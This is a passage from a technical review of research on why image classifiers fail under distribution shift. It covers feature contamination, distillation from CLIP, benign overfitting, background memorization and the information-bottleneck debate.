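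Simulations by Zhang and colleagues agree with the theorems. With 32 relevant features, 32 background features and 256 neurons, the loss soon approached zero in the familiar context but stayed high in the new one. Linear networks did well in both contexts. The effect also appeared with smoother alternatives to ReLU, with a different training procedure, and with a labeling rule that no weighted sum of the features could express, so it doesn't depend on the assumptions that simplified the proof.

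### Contamination without overfitting

This account does not involve a limited training set. As in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, every training step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network has no fixed set of images to memorize. Each batch is also large enough that its average is nearly exact. The network's loss is as low on new examples from the familiar context as on its training examples, so by the classical definition it has not overfitted.

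The network has overfitted by Müller and Klausing's definition, because it uses the background as well as the relevant features. Geirhos and colleagues would even call its rule a shortcut, since the rule fails only when conditions change. But the background was never a proxy for anything and never predicted the label.

The usual remedies for overfitting wouldn't help much in this setting. The supply of examples from the same source is already unlimited, so adding more changes nothing. Training already includes weight decay, and the theorems still hold. Early stopping wouldn't help much either, because the background weights build up at the same time as the relevant ones, so there is no point at which the network has learned only what it needs. More varied backgrounds could help, since the growth of the background weights depends on a background that is typically present.

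A network can also learn uncorrelated features from individual training images. *How Spurious Features are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) analyses this process, using "spurious" for features with no correlation to the task.

### Does it happen in image classifiers?

The theorems cover two-layer networks with two classes. To look for signs of the same process in deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues measured how often neurons fire for each class in a ResNet-50 and in a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. After training, most classes rarely activated a given neuron and a few activated it often, as the theory requires. But in the later layers of the ResNet and throughout the transformer, this asymmetry was already present with random weights. Training is therefore not its only source in deep networks, although the background formula requires only the asymmetry, whatever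 its cause.

Their test on real images used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They added a border of brick-red pixels to the training images, which left the original contents intact and gave no information about the label. They then trained one ResNet-32 on the original images and another on the bordered ones. Finally, they visualised the patterns that neurons near the end of each network respond to. The patterns from the second network had visibly different colours, with red areas that the first lacked.

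This is evidence that a deep network can retain a feature that is useless for its task, but it doesn't show that the network relies on that feature. Zhang and colleagues compared pictures of the learned features and did not report how changing the border affected accuracy. They also used adversarial training, which makes such pictures easier to interpret but isn't how most classifiers are trained.

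Heatmaps provide slightly more direct evidence about the network's decisions. For a network trained on photographs, clip art and paintings, the heatmap was strongest over the object in familiar styles and weaker there in unfamiliar ones. It also weakened over the object when Zhang and colleagues changed only an image's style. A contaminated neuron would produce this result, because a new background lowers its output even when the object is unchanged. But so would a neuron that recognizes objects less well in an unfamiliar style, and we can't distinguish the two from the heatmaps.

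### Copying a robust network

The largest experiment in *Feature Contamination* tests whether a network generalizes to new contexts if it learns directly from a good representation. The teachers were mostly versions of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on a vast number of web images and their captions, and that is unusually robust to changes in the images. For each teacher, Zhang and colleagues gave a student network the same architecture but random starting weights, then trained it to reproduce the teacher's representation of every training image, a method called distillation. They then froze both networks, trained a linear classifier on each representation, and compared the results on familiar and shifted images.

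The experiments used eight shifted datasets and six teachers: five versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Five of the datasets are alternative test sets for ImageNet, and the table shows their average. The other three contain images of animals at new camera-trap sites, tumour images from a new hospital, and sketches used to test networks trained on photographs, paintings and clip art. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the camera traps, where the score runs from 0 to 100 and gives each species equal weight.

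| Teacher and task | Familiar: teacher | Familiar: student | Shifted: teacher | Shifted: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70.4 | 69.9 | 39.4 | 31.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-101, ImageNet | 72.3 | 72.3 | 45.3 | 35.2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x4, ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.3 | 51.5 | 41.4 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x16, ImageNet | 80.2 | 79.7 | 60.6 | 48.3 |
| CLIP transformer, ImageNet | 79.4 | 73.6 | 57.6 | 37.1 |
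| ImageNet ResNet-50, camera traps | 49.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 13.8 |
| CLIP transformer, tumours | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, sketches | 87.0 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 64.8 |

On the ImageNet test sets, the students had more effective robustness than ordinary networks, but closed only about half of the gap to the teachers. The four ResNet students are the most informative because they matched their teachers almost exactly on familiar images but fell 8 to 12 points behind on shifted ones. The tumour student also matched its teacher on familiar images and fell 3 points behind on shifted ones. The other three students were well behind on familiar images too, so part of their deficit on shifted images comes from copying the teacher less successfully.

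Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious features can't explain the gap in robustness between teacher and student. If the teacher's representation contained any, the student would have learned them too, and they would reduce both models' robustness equally. Zhang and colleagues also reject the explanation that CLIP had an advantage from seeing images like those in the shifted test sets, because in an earlier experiment CLIP kept its robustness after researchers removed the training images most similar to those sets.

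That second argument is now much weaker. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) re-examined the pruned collection from that experiment and found that at least 6.4% of its images, around 11 million, were still drawings, paintings and other renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that were almost all natural photographs, and it classified 17.8% of renditions correctly. When they replaced 16 million of the photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 42.1%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. CLIP's success with sketches thus depends largely on training with similar pictures, and a student that learns from ImageNet's photographs is trained on very few of them.

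The results for the separate test sets fit this explanation. The four ResNet students trailed their teachers by 13 to 19 points on renditions, 11 to 16 on sketches, and 5 to 8 on ObjectNet, which has photographs of objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. ObjectNet is the closest of the five test sets to a pure change of context. Exposure to renditions doesn't explain the gap there, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP trained only on photographs kept its effective robustness on shifted photographs. Contamination could be responsible for this gap, but CLIP had also trained on a far wider range of photographs than the students, and many different networks could reproduce its representation on ImageNet while differing from it elsewhere. The experiment shows that a good representation of familiar images isn't enough for robustness, but it doesn't isolate the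 reason.

### Does varied training separate the features?

If networks absorb whatever background is typical of their training images, CLIP should have absorbed a great deal. To explain why it is robust anyway, Zhang and colleagues offer a conjecture: pre-training on a sufficiently diverse dataset does not remove uncorrelated features but makes them linear in the representation. A representation is linear in this sense if it is roughly a sum,

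representation ≈ (part for the object) + (part for the background)

so that the last layer can use the object's part and ignore the background's. In a contaminated neuron, the object and background have already merged, and the last layer can only turn the whole neuron up or down. On this view, a robust network retains irrelevant features without relying on them. The Waterbirds networks that Kirichenko and colleagues studied, which started from ImageNet weights, behaved much like this, with scores close to the sum of a bird score and a background score.

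Zhang and colleagues found support for the conjecture in experiments on photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A ResNet-50 trained on the first three styles classified 76.5% of the sketches correctly. A linear classifier on the representation of CLIP's ResNet-50 reached 85.7%, although it did slightly worse on those three styles. Linear probes trained to identify an image's style had an error of 1.0% on the ordinary network's representation and 0.2% on CLIP's, so style was easier to identify from the representation of the more robust network.

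Two things weaken this evidence. A 1% error means style was easy to read from the ordinary network too. And *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a successful linear probe doesn't establish that a representation is linear. In its simulation, a probe could read two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained network about a hundred neurons wide, but in wide untrained networks those variables linearly accounted for only around 20% of the variation. The rest was curved structure that the probe did not detect. In a trained network of the same kind with strong weight decay, the variables linearly accounted for 99%.

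Kutluozen and colleagues ran the same check on six pretrained vision transformers, including CLIP, using computer-drawn scenes whose contents they knew exactly. The representations had more linear structure than random ones but were far from fully linear. The check is stricter than the conjecture, though, because it requires the chosen properties to account for most of the variation in the representation. A last layer can ignore a background that contributes little, as long as it is separate.

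The closest test of whether variety makes representations linear comes from Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They trained ResNet-50s from scratch on simple images with two properties, such as shape and colour, showed them only some of the possible combinations, and tested them on the rest. The outcome depended on the share of combinations in training:

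- With less than about 10%, probes could not read the properties reliably, and accuracy on unseen combinations was no better than chance.
- With 25% to 75%, probes read the properties perfectly, but accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60% to 80%.
- With more than 75%, the representation was close to a sum of one part per property, and accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets.

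Adding more images of the same combinations helped little. With four times as many images, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 points on unseen combinations.

These results support the part of the conjecture that links variety to linearity. But Uselis and colleagues trained their networks to predict both properties, whereas the conjecture is about backgrounds that the task does not require a network to predict. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) has a similar restriction. It proves that networks with a bias towards simple functions can recover the variables behind their data, provided that they train on many tasks at once. A direct test of the conjecture would vary a background that is not part of any label, and measure both how close the representation is to a sum and how much the decision changes with the background.

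Existing pretrained networks have some of the required structure. Uselis and colleagues estimated a separate part of the representation for each property value, using only two combinations per value. They prove that this is enough for perfect results if the representation is exactly a sum of these parts. On realistic renderings of animals in different virtual worlds, this method identified the world with more than 90% accuracy in every network they tried. Accuracy was lower for other properties, and no network was close to perfect on all of them. The background was among the most separable properties, as expected from the conjecture.

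The idea that separate parts help in new contexts has better support. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that under standard training, a network can handle unseen combinations of properties only if its representation is a sum of parts, with the parts for different properties at right angles. Among pretrained networks, including CLIP, those closer to this structure also did better on unseen combinations.

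Comparisons of training methods support the same conclusion. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune CLIP that encourages the network to keep information about an image's style but prevents the decision layer from using it. This method did better on unfamiliar data than ordinary fine-tuning, while an established method that removes style information from the whole image encoder did worse.

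In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP networks on controlled mixtures of images and tested them on sketches. Accuracy was 19.5% after training almost entirely on photographs, 30.1% after adding several other styles but no sketches, and 44.3% when training included sketches of the tested classes. Adding other styles therefore helped, but not as much as including those sketches. The paper emphasizes that networks that generalized well used more of the same internal features across styles. This is compatible with the conjecture, because when a representation is a sum of parts, the object's part is the same in every style.

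However, later layers may mix properties that an earlier layer keeps separate. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) reports that image-generating networks often failed on new combinations of properties even when their inputs represented each property separately, because later layers mixed the properties again and memorized the training examples. These networks generate images instead of classifying them, but in a classifier, any layer after the one where researchers measure linearity could also mix the object and background again.

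## How does fitting a limited set of images store details that fail in a new context?

Feature contamination can happen even if a network never sees the same image twice. But most classifiers train repeatedly on one limited set of images, which gives them another way to learn irrelevant features. In a few hundred photographs, some background details will correlate with the label by chance, and a network that fits the photographs closely enough will also fit those chance correlations.

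### One irrelevant feature in a linear model

In a linear model, we can calculate how much harm this does and how the harm depends on training length. The model predicts a number, such as a danger rating, as a weighted sum of the features. We start with all the weights at zero, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes them in small steps that reduce the average squared error on the training images.

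If the features vary independently of one another in the training images, each weight w moves towards w*, the value that best fits the training ratings. Its speed is proportional to v, the variance of the feature in those images. After training time t, which is the number of steps multiplied by their size, the weight is

w = w* × (1 − exp(−v × t))

Real features often vary together, but they can be combined into directions that vary independently, and the formula also holds for these directions. *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026) gives the general version and notes that the stopping time controls which directions the model fits.

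Suppose greenery hardly varies between photographs of the railway yard, with a variance of 0.01, and has no bearing on danger. There are 100 photographs, and the people who rated them made random errors with a variance of 1. The correct weight for greenery is 0. But the photographs with too high a rating will happen to contain slightly more greenery than the rest, or slightly less, so the best-fitting weight w* is not 0. The expected value of its square is

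noise variance ÷ (number of images × v) = 1 ÷ (100 × 0.01) = 1

A feature that varies little needs a large weight to fit a given set of random errors. In the yard, greenery has a variance of only 0.01, so this weight adds just 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 to the expected squared error on new photographs, where errors in the ratings already contribute 1. Along a wooded line where greenery has a variance of 1, the same weight adds 1 and doubles the error.

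The table shows how these figures grow during training. The last column gives the error that remains because training has not finished fitting a relevant feature with a variance of 1 and a correct weight of 1.

| Training time | Share of w* fitted | Added error in the yard | Added error on the wooded line | Error left from the relevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.14 |
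| 5 | 5% | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Complete fit | 100% | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 |

Training is useful up to about t = 5 because it fits the relevant feature. After that, it fits almost only greenery. The error in the yard rises by only about 1%, which would be hard to notice on a few hundred test photographs, but the error on the wooded line doubles. In this model, over-training has the effect commonly claimed.

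These numbers are illustrative. With fifty such features, the error in the yard would rise by half, and an ordinary test would reveal the problem. If greenery varied as little along the new line as in the yard, the weight would add no more error there than in the yard.

The pattern also appears beyond this example. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) discusses linear models that fit every training label exactly. Replacing one training example can noticeably change such a model's predictions, but mostly in directions that contribute little to the average error on familiar data.

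Early stopping can help in the familiar context too. In simulations with 100 examples and 1,000 features, *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization* (2022) found that the best early-stopped model predicted much better than one that fitted the examples completely. Whether stopping early helps depends on the step size and the variances, and *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) derives the conditions.

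Unlike greenery, which varied independently of the relevant feature, a spurious feature may be correlated with it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses a linear model with this kind of correlation. The weight on the non-core feature grows throughout training, while the core features gain extra weight and then lose it. Stopping when the extra weight peaks reduces reliance on the non-core feature with little downside if the correlation is nearly perfect, but has almost no benefit if the correlation is weak. The effect of stopping early depends on the order in which the model learns the features. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, the spurious feature dominates at the start, so stopping early would preserve the shortcut.

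### When a complete fit stays harmless

A model that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, can still predict well on new examples. This is usually called benign overfitting, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses "benign interpolation" instead, because "overfitting" already implies poor results on new data.

Linear models can fit noisy labels with little effect on predictions when the data vary strongly in a few major directions and weakly in a very large number of minor ones. If the minor directions far outnumber the training examples, each absorbs only a tiny part of the noise. A new example is then very unlikely to resemble the particular combination that absorbed the noise, so the noise hardly affects its prediction.

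A new context can change this by making the minor directions vary more. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, prove bounds on the resulting error for linear models that fit their training data exactly. Each direction's contribution to the error from noisy labels is proportional to the ratio of its variance in the new context to its variance in training. For greenery, that ratio was 100. If all k major directions change by a factor α and all the minor ones by a factor β, then up to constants,

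error in the familiar context ≈ k/n + n/R

error in the new context ≈ α × k/n + β × n/R

where n is the number of training examples and R is the effective number of minor directions.

With 100 examples, 5 major directions and R = 1,000, the error in the familiar context is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. If the minor directions become ten times as variable, the error rises to 1.05. With R = 100,000, the same change raises it only from 0.051 to 0.06. Having more minor directions therefore reduces the error caused by changes in them, but not the error caused by changes in the major ones.

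A shift that doesn't increase variation in either kind of direction does no harm and can reduce the error. Mallinar and colleagues showed this with linear models that sorted small photographs into two classes. Blurring the test pictures removed variation and improved accuracy, while adding noise increased variation in the minor directions and lowered accuracy.

The harmless cases carry over only partly to neural networks. Mallinar and colleagues found that networks behaved like the linear models when each example had more input values than there were training examples. When there were more examples than input values, both kinds of shift made the predictions worse, though the shifts that the theory classes as harmful did more damage. ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 behaved in this second way, and most image classifiers are also trained on many images. Blur and noise are also very different from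 a change of place.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, allow the new context to vary in any direction. They study ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, much like weight decay. They prove that overfitting stays benign if changes in the major directions are limited and the total variation in the minor directions is similar to that in training, or smaller. How this variation is spread among the minor directions does not matter.

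They also construct a case where the new context gives every direction the same large variance. The extra error then shrinks no faster than 1/√n as the number of training examples n grows, whatever the strength of the penalty. Without the shift, it can shrink like 1/n. Training on a hundred times as many images would therefore reduce the extra error by a factor of ten at best, instead of a hundred.

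This happens because a penalty strong enough to suppress the minor directions also noticeably shrinks the weights in the major ones. Their theorem doesn't cover early stopping, which should do better here. Under gradient descent, the unfitted part of a major direction decays exponentially, so training can finish fitting it before fitting much of the minor ones.

Tang and colleagues show that another method, principal component regression, keeps the 1/n rate. It uses only the directions in which the training data vary most. This works if those directions contain what matters for the prediction, but in photographs they may not. The sky above the yard could easily vary more from picture to picture than a person's orientation, and the method would then keep the sky and discard the orientation.

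### Storing noise without using it

In benign overfitting, a model retains memorized details without relying on them much for its predictions. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, makes this distinction precise for errors in the training labels. Storage is the information the model contains about the training labels, and expression is how much its prediction for a new input depends on which training examples it received.

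Nikolaou proves that all models that exactly fit their training labels store the same amount of label noise. In one test task, the label depended on a single feature, 16 other features were irrelevant, and 15% of the labels were wrong. Five methods each fitted 4,096 examples almost perfectly, so each had to store about 2,400 bits of noise, but their error rates on new examples exceeded the lowest possible rate by 0.1 to 13 percentage points. The best method kept a table of the training labels and used it only for inputs it had already seen.

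Expression can differ from one input to another. The greenery weight is the same in the yard and on the wooded line, but the noise it has absorbed adds a hundred times as much variance to predictions on the wooded line. Low expression on familiar images therefore doesn't guarantee low expression elsewhere.

### Memorizing a random background

A network can memorize a background even when the labels are correct. Bombari and Mondelli study correctly labeled pictures, each with its own background that carries no information about the label. They ask how much a trained model's output for the background alone reveals about the label of the picture it came from.

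Imagine training a model twice, once with a certain photograph and once without it. The model that trained on the photograph fits it exactly, so the two outputs for it differ by

label − prediction of the model that never saw the photograph

Bombari and Mondelli call this difference the stability of the model with respect to the photograph. It is also an ordinary prediction error on a new image, so it tends to be small for a model that generalizes well.

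If we replace the object in the photograph but keep the background, the difference between the two models' outputs shrinks to a fraction γ of its original size. This fraction, called the feature alignment, measures how similar the model's features are for the altered and original photographs.

For example, suppose the label is 1 and γ is 0.25. If the model trained without the photograph predicts 0.2 for it, training on the photograph moves the output for its background by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 towards the label. If that model already predicts 0.9, the output for the background moves by only 0.025. The model therefore memorizes little from a photograph it can already classify using what it learned from other images.

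Bombari and Mondelli prove that in two simplified kinds of network, γ is nearly the same for every training picture. Its value depends on α, the share of the picture that the background occupies, and on the activation function, the rule by which neurons turn their summed inputs into outputs. For two of the functions they tested, the formula gives α² and α⁸. If the background fills half the picture, switching from the first function to the second therefore lowers γ from 0.25 to about 0.004.

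The link between background and label is at most proportional to γ times the square root of the test error, so memorization must weaken as the model generalizes better. But γ is never zero when the background is part of the image, so some memorization remains as long as the model makes errors on new images.

Bombari and Mondelli added a different frame of random noise around each training image in two standard datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. After training, they blacked out the pictures and showed the networks only the frames. As the number of training images increased, accuracy on ordinary test images rose, and the networks recovered fewer labels from the frames. Convolutional networks and ResNets showed the same trend.

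These results concern the number of images, and the theory describes models that have already fitted the training set completely, so neither shows what happens as training gets longer. A memorized background is also more dangerous where it was learned than in a new place. If a network has linked a particular bush to a coyote, it can misclassify a rabbit sitting in front of the same bush, but a new camera site will have different bushes. Memorized backgrounds would cause errors there only if the new scenery resembled the old in the network's representation.

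### Recognizing an object from a patch of water

In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023), Meehan, Bordes and colleagues measured how this kind of memorization changes with the number of epochs in self-supervised networks, which learn from pictures without labels. During training, such a network receives different crops of a picture and learns to give them similar representations. A crop that shows only water can therefore get a representation close to that of the swan in the same photograph.

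This could come from ordinary correlation, because swans are often on water. To separate memorization from correlation, Meehan and colleagues divided ImageNet pictures into three sets. They trained a target network on one set and a reference network on another, and kept the third for decoding. The test for each picture in the target network's training set had three steps:

- They cut out the largest piece of background that did not overlap any marked object.
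- They found the pictures in the third set whose representations were closest to that of the background piece, and used their labels to guess the missing object.
- They repeated the guess with the reference network, which had trained on similar pictures but not on this one.

If both networks guess correctly, correlation is enough to explain the correct guesses. The déjà vu score is the difference in accuracy between the target and reference networks, each measured on the 20% of pictures where its guesses are most confident.

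In one photograph of a dam, the background piece showed only water. The reference network matched it with things commonly found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines, but the target network matched it with dams. In some photographs, the target network also distinguished European from American badgers by their backgrounds, although ImageNet puts both in one class.

With 300,000 training pictures and a method called VICReg, the score rose from under 10% after 250 epochs to over 30% after 1,000. Meehan and colleagues also trained a linear probe to name the objects and compared its accuracy on training and test pictures. The gap between the two, which is the usual check for overfitting, changed by only a few percentage points after 250 epochs, so it didn't reveal the rise. Using more pictures didn't lower the score, which was about the same with 100,000 pictures as with 500,000.

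After 1,000 epochs, the target network alone recovered the object for more than 15% of its training pictures. The reference network alone did so for up to 5%, which must be due to chance. Subtracting these chance successes leaves at least 10% of the training set memorized.

This is some of the clearest evidence that longer training can make a network store more background detail from individual images, but it applies much less to ordinary classifiers. A supervised classifier had a déjà vu score of 8.9%, compared with more than 30% for the two highest-scoring self-supervised methods. Most of the measurements also used the output of extra final layers that researchers normally remove before using a self-supervised network. Removing these layers lowered the score considerably, although researchers could still reconstruct some training pictures from the output of the remaining layers.

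Meehan and colleagues also fine-tuned a self-supervised network, training it further to classify the pictures. Such training can reduce this kind of memorization and then bring it back. The score fell sharply in the first epochs as accuracy on new pictures improved, but it began to rise after 5 epochs and was almost back to its original value by 20.

The study assessed a privacy risk and didn't measure accuracy in new contexts. A network that associates one patch of water with one dam won't necessarily predict a dam when given an image of other water. The score measures what the representation retains about training images, but a classifier built on that representation may not rely on any of it.

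### Memorization in CLIP

Later work applied the same approach to CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, again using a reference model to rule out ordinary correlation. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) reports that CLIP can "remember" objects in its training images that the captions don't mention.

In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) introduced a memorization score that doesn't require object detection. They train one model with a given image-caption pair and another without it, then compare how well each model matches the image to the caption. By this measure, CLIP memorizes pairs with wrong or imprecise captions most strongly. When they shuffled the captions of 500 images, those pairs averaged 0.59, compared with 0.44 for correctly captioned pairs.

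CLIP's memorization falls between that of supervised and self-supervised networks. Like a supervised classifier, it memorizes images whose labels, in this case captions, don't fit, but it also memorizes unusual images, as self-supervised networks do. The same kinds of image-caption pairs stood out when Wang and colleagues trained a model without repeating any image, so a model can retain some pairs more strongly than others without training on them for many epochs.

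Training CLIP with five captions per image instead of one lowered its average memorization score from 0.438 to 0.423 and raised the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet from 63.1% to 64.9%. Removing the 100 most memorized pairs from training also improved performance, probably because many of them had wrong captions. Removing many more did more harm than removing pairs at random, since this also took away unusual but correct examples that the model could learn from.

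*MultiMem* (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) extended the score to models that also handle audio and video. Reducing memorization by up to 20% again improved performance in ordinary classification and in retrieving matching items. These results don't establish that memorization makes a model less robust to new backgrounds.

### How memorized exceptions protect a shortcut

Memorization could also do harm indirectly, by removing the need to learn the relevant feature. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier for cows and camels. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand, and the other 100 have the backgrounds reversed. Once the classifier has learned the background, only the 100 exceptions still have a high loss.

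If the photographs contain only an animal and a background, the classifier can fit the exceptions only by giving the animal more weight. It eventually does this and works well on both backgrounds. But if every photograph also has unique details, such as an arrangement of pebbles, the classifier can use them to memorize the exceptions. The loss on the exceptions then falls to almost nothing, and training no longer pushes the classifier to learn the animal.

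Bayat and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier. Each example has a relevant feature, a spurious feature and many random details. When the details are negligible, the classifier learns to rely only on the relevant feature. When they are substantial, it still fits every training example, but its predictions on new examples follow the spurious feature. The proof assumes that there are enough details to tell the examples apart and that the spurious feature is easier to learn than those details.

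Here, one of the two failures that Müller and Klausing distinguish causes the other. The classifier overfits by memorizing pebbles, and as a result it uses the background instead of the animal. The pebbles have almost no effect on new photographs. The classifier does worse on those photographs because, with the pebbles available during training, it did not learn the animal's features.

The effect of longer training therefore depends on the data. If the photographs had no random details, longer training would correct the shortcut that stopping early would leave in place, but when they do have such details, it only completes the memorization. An ordinary test would give some warning of this memorization, since accuracy would be 100% on the training photographs but only 90% on new ones with the same mix of backgrounds. The gap between the two accuracies would be smaller if the exceptions were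 rarer.

Bayat and colleagues argue that spurious correlations do not always cause poor generalization by themselves, but do so in combination with memorization. This is true in their model but not everywhere. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network had no repeated examples to memorize, yet it learned a shortcut when exceptions to the shortcut were rare enough.

Memorization can also be harmless. In a small regression problem with noisy targets, Bayat and colleagues varied only the strength of the example-specific details. When the details were weak, the model learned the true curve and used them to fit the noise, as in benign overfitting. When they were ten times as strong, it learned the curve only partly. Without them, it could fit the noise only by distorting the curve it learned, and it failed badly on new examples. The researchers note that early stopping can generally prevent this last kind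 of overfitting.

To test whether networks memorize exceptions in photographs, they used Waterbirds. They estimated how much the network's prediction for each training picture depended on having that picture in the training set. After ordinary training, this dependence was stronger for birds on the wrong background than for birds on the usual one, as their account predicts.

Their remedy, memorization-aware training, changes the loss so that exceptions count for more. It starts by training two networks on random halves of the pictures. Each then predicts labels for the half it has not seen, where it can't use memorized details and falls back on the background. While the final classifier trains, the procedure adds the logarithms of these predicted probabilities, after a correction for systematic errors, to the classifier's scores:

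loss = −log of the correct label's probability in softmax(score + log held-out probability)

For example, suppose the held-out prediction for a cow on grass is 90% cow and 10% camel. Even while the classifier's own scores are zero, the combined probability of "cow" is 0.9, so there is little left to learn from this picture. For a cow on sand, the held-out probability of "cow" might be 10%. To reach a combined probability of 0.99, the classifier's own score for "cow" must exceed its score for "camel" by 6.8 on sand but only 2.4 on grass, compared with 4.6 in ordinary training. Because the added term already supplies what the background predicts, the classifier gains little by learning the background again.

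On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1% when the researchers could use background labels to choose between versions of the classifier. Without those labels, ordinary training reached 66.4% and the new method 88.1%. On a collection of celebrity portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 90.5% with labels. Two other methods did slightly better on Waterbirds, at about 90%, so reducing memorization isn't the only way to achieve this improvement. The new method also reduced the training pictures' influence on their own predictions, compared with ordinary training, and the difference between typical pictures and exceptions largely disappeared.

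## Do irrelevant features fade or persist as training goes on?

The view that over-training leaves a classifier with too many features assumes that irrelevant features build up in the representation during training, or at least stay there. A well-known theory of how networks learn holds instead that a network learns the labels quickly and then spends most of its training discarding information it doesn't need. If that were generally true, stopping early would leave more irrelevant features in the representation than training for longer.

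### Does training compress the input?

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby set out the theory in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They describe each layer by its mutual information with the input and with the label. Mutual information is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For a layer T, an input X and a label Y, the ideal layer minimizes

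I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y)

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth. Such a layer keeps what predicts the label and little else. This trade-off is known as the information bottleneck.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks with up to seven small layers to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer compression phase, the layers slowly lost information about the input while the training error stayed small. They attribute this loss to the randomness of training, in which each step uses only a sample of the examples. Once the error is small, the steps are mostly noise, and the weights drift among settings that fit the labels about equally well. The researchers believe this compression is largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep networks.

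Saxe, Bansal and colleagues dispute all of this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019). They attribute the compression to the way Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured it. The neurons used the tanh activation function, which maps any sum into the range from −1 to 1, and the measurement divided this range into 30 equal bins. The top bin starts at 0.933, which tanh reaches when the sum is about 1.7. As the weights grow during training, most sums go well above 1.7 or well below −1.7. Nearly all outputs then land in the two outermost bins, and the measured information falls towards one bit per neuron. The bins exist only in the measurement, so the next layer still receives 0.95 and 0.99 as different numbers. When Saxe and colleagues used ReLU, which has no upper limit, the measured information about the input rose throughout training.

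Tanh networks compressed their input just as much when every training step used all the examples, so compression did not depend on randomness in training. It also did not prevent overfitting. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed their input but still overfitted modestly, while some linear networks predicted new examples well without compressing their input.

In a further experiment, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the answer and 70 were noise. The network's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs first grew and then shrank, while the network was still learning the relevant ones. A measure of total information would miss this decline, because the gain in relevant information offset it and the total did not fall.

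### Measurements on image networks

Studies of image networks disagree about total compression. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard networks, even with tanh. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) estimates mutual information with trained decoders instead of bins, and argues that modern networks with ReLU-type neurons do compress. Much of the disagreement may come from the methods, since estimates of mutual information depend heavily on how researchers calculate them.

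In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of a layer's input a decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output in nine networks trained on ImageNet. In seven of them, the share of the input's variation that the decoder could recover fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers that take input from more than one position at a time.

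Much of that loss comes from the architecture. Even with random weights, a layer must lose information if it has fewer outputs than its input has independent directions. To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues compared each trained layer with a random one of the same shape, and found that the difference varied across architectures. Training also had opposing effects. Giving a random layer the trained layer's input directions tended to raise recoverability, while making its neurons fire as rarely as the trained ones lowered it. These results count against a general rule that training compresses the input, but they don't distinguish relevant from irrelevant information.

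*How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (2019) does make that distinction. It followed face recognition networks as they learned to identify people. The final layer's information about identity increased during training, while its information about head angle, age and sex decreased at the same time, as in the linear network with 70 noise inputs. Head angle is the clearest case of an irrelevant feature, since a person's sex rarely differs between photographs and can help to identify them.

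### Shape, texture and colour

Researchers rarely know exactly which features in photographs correlate with which labels, so Hermann and Lampinen generated their own images in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). In one set, each image showed one of ten shapes with one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In another, many copies of a small letter formed a large letter, with the large letter as the shape and the small letter as the texture.

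They trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older image network, to name one of these features while the others were uncorrelated with the label. They then trained linear probes to read every feature from the upper layers of both these networks and untrained ones.

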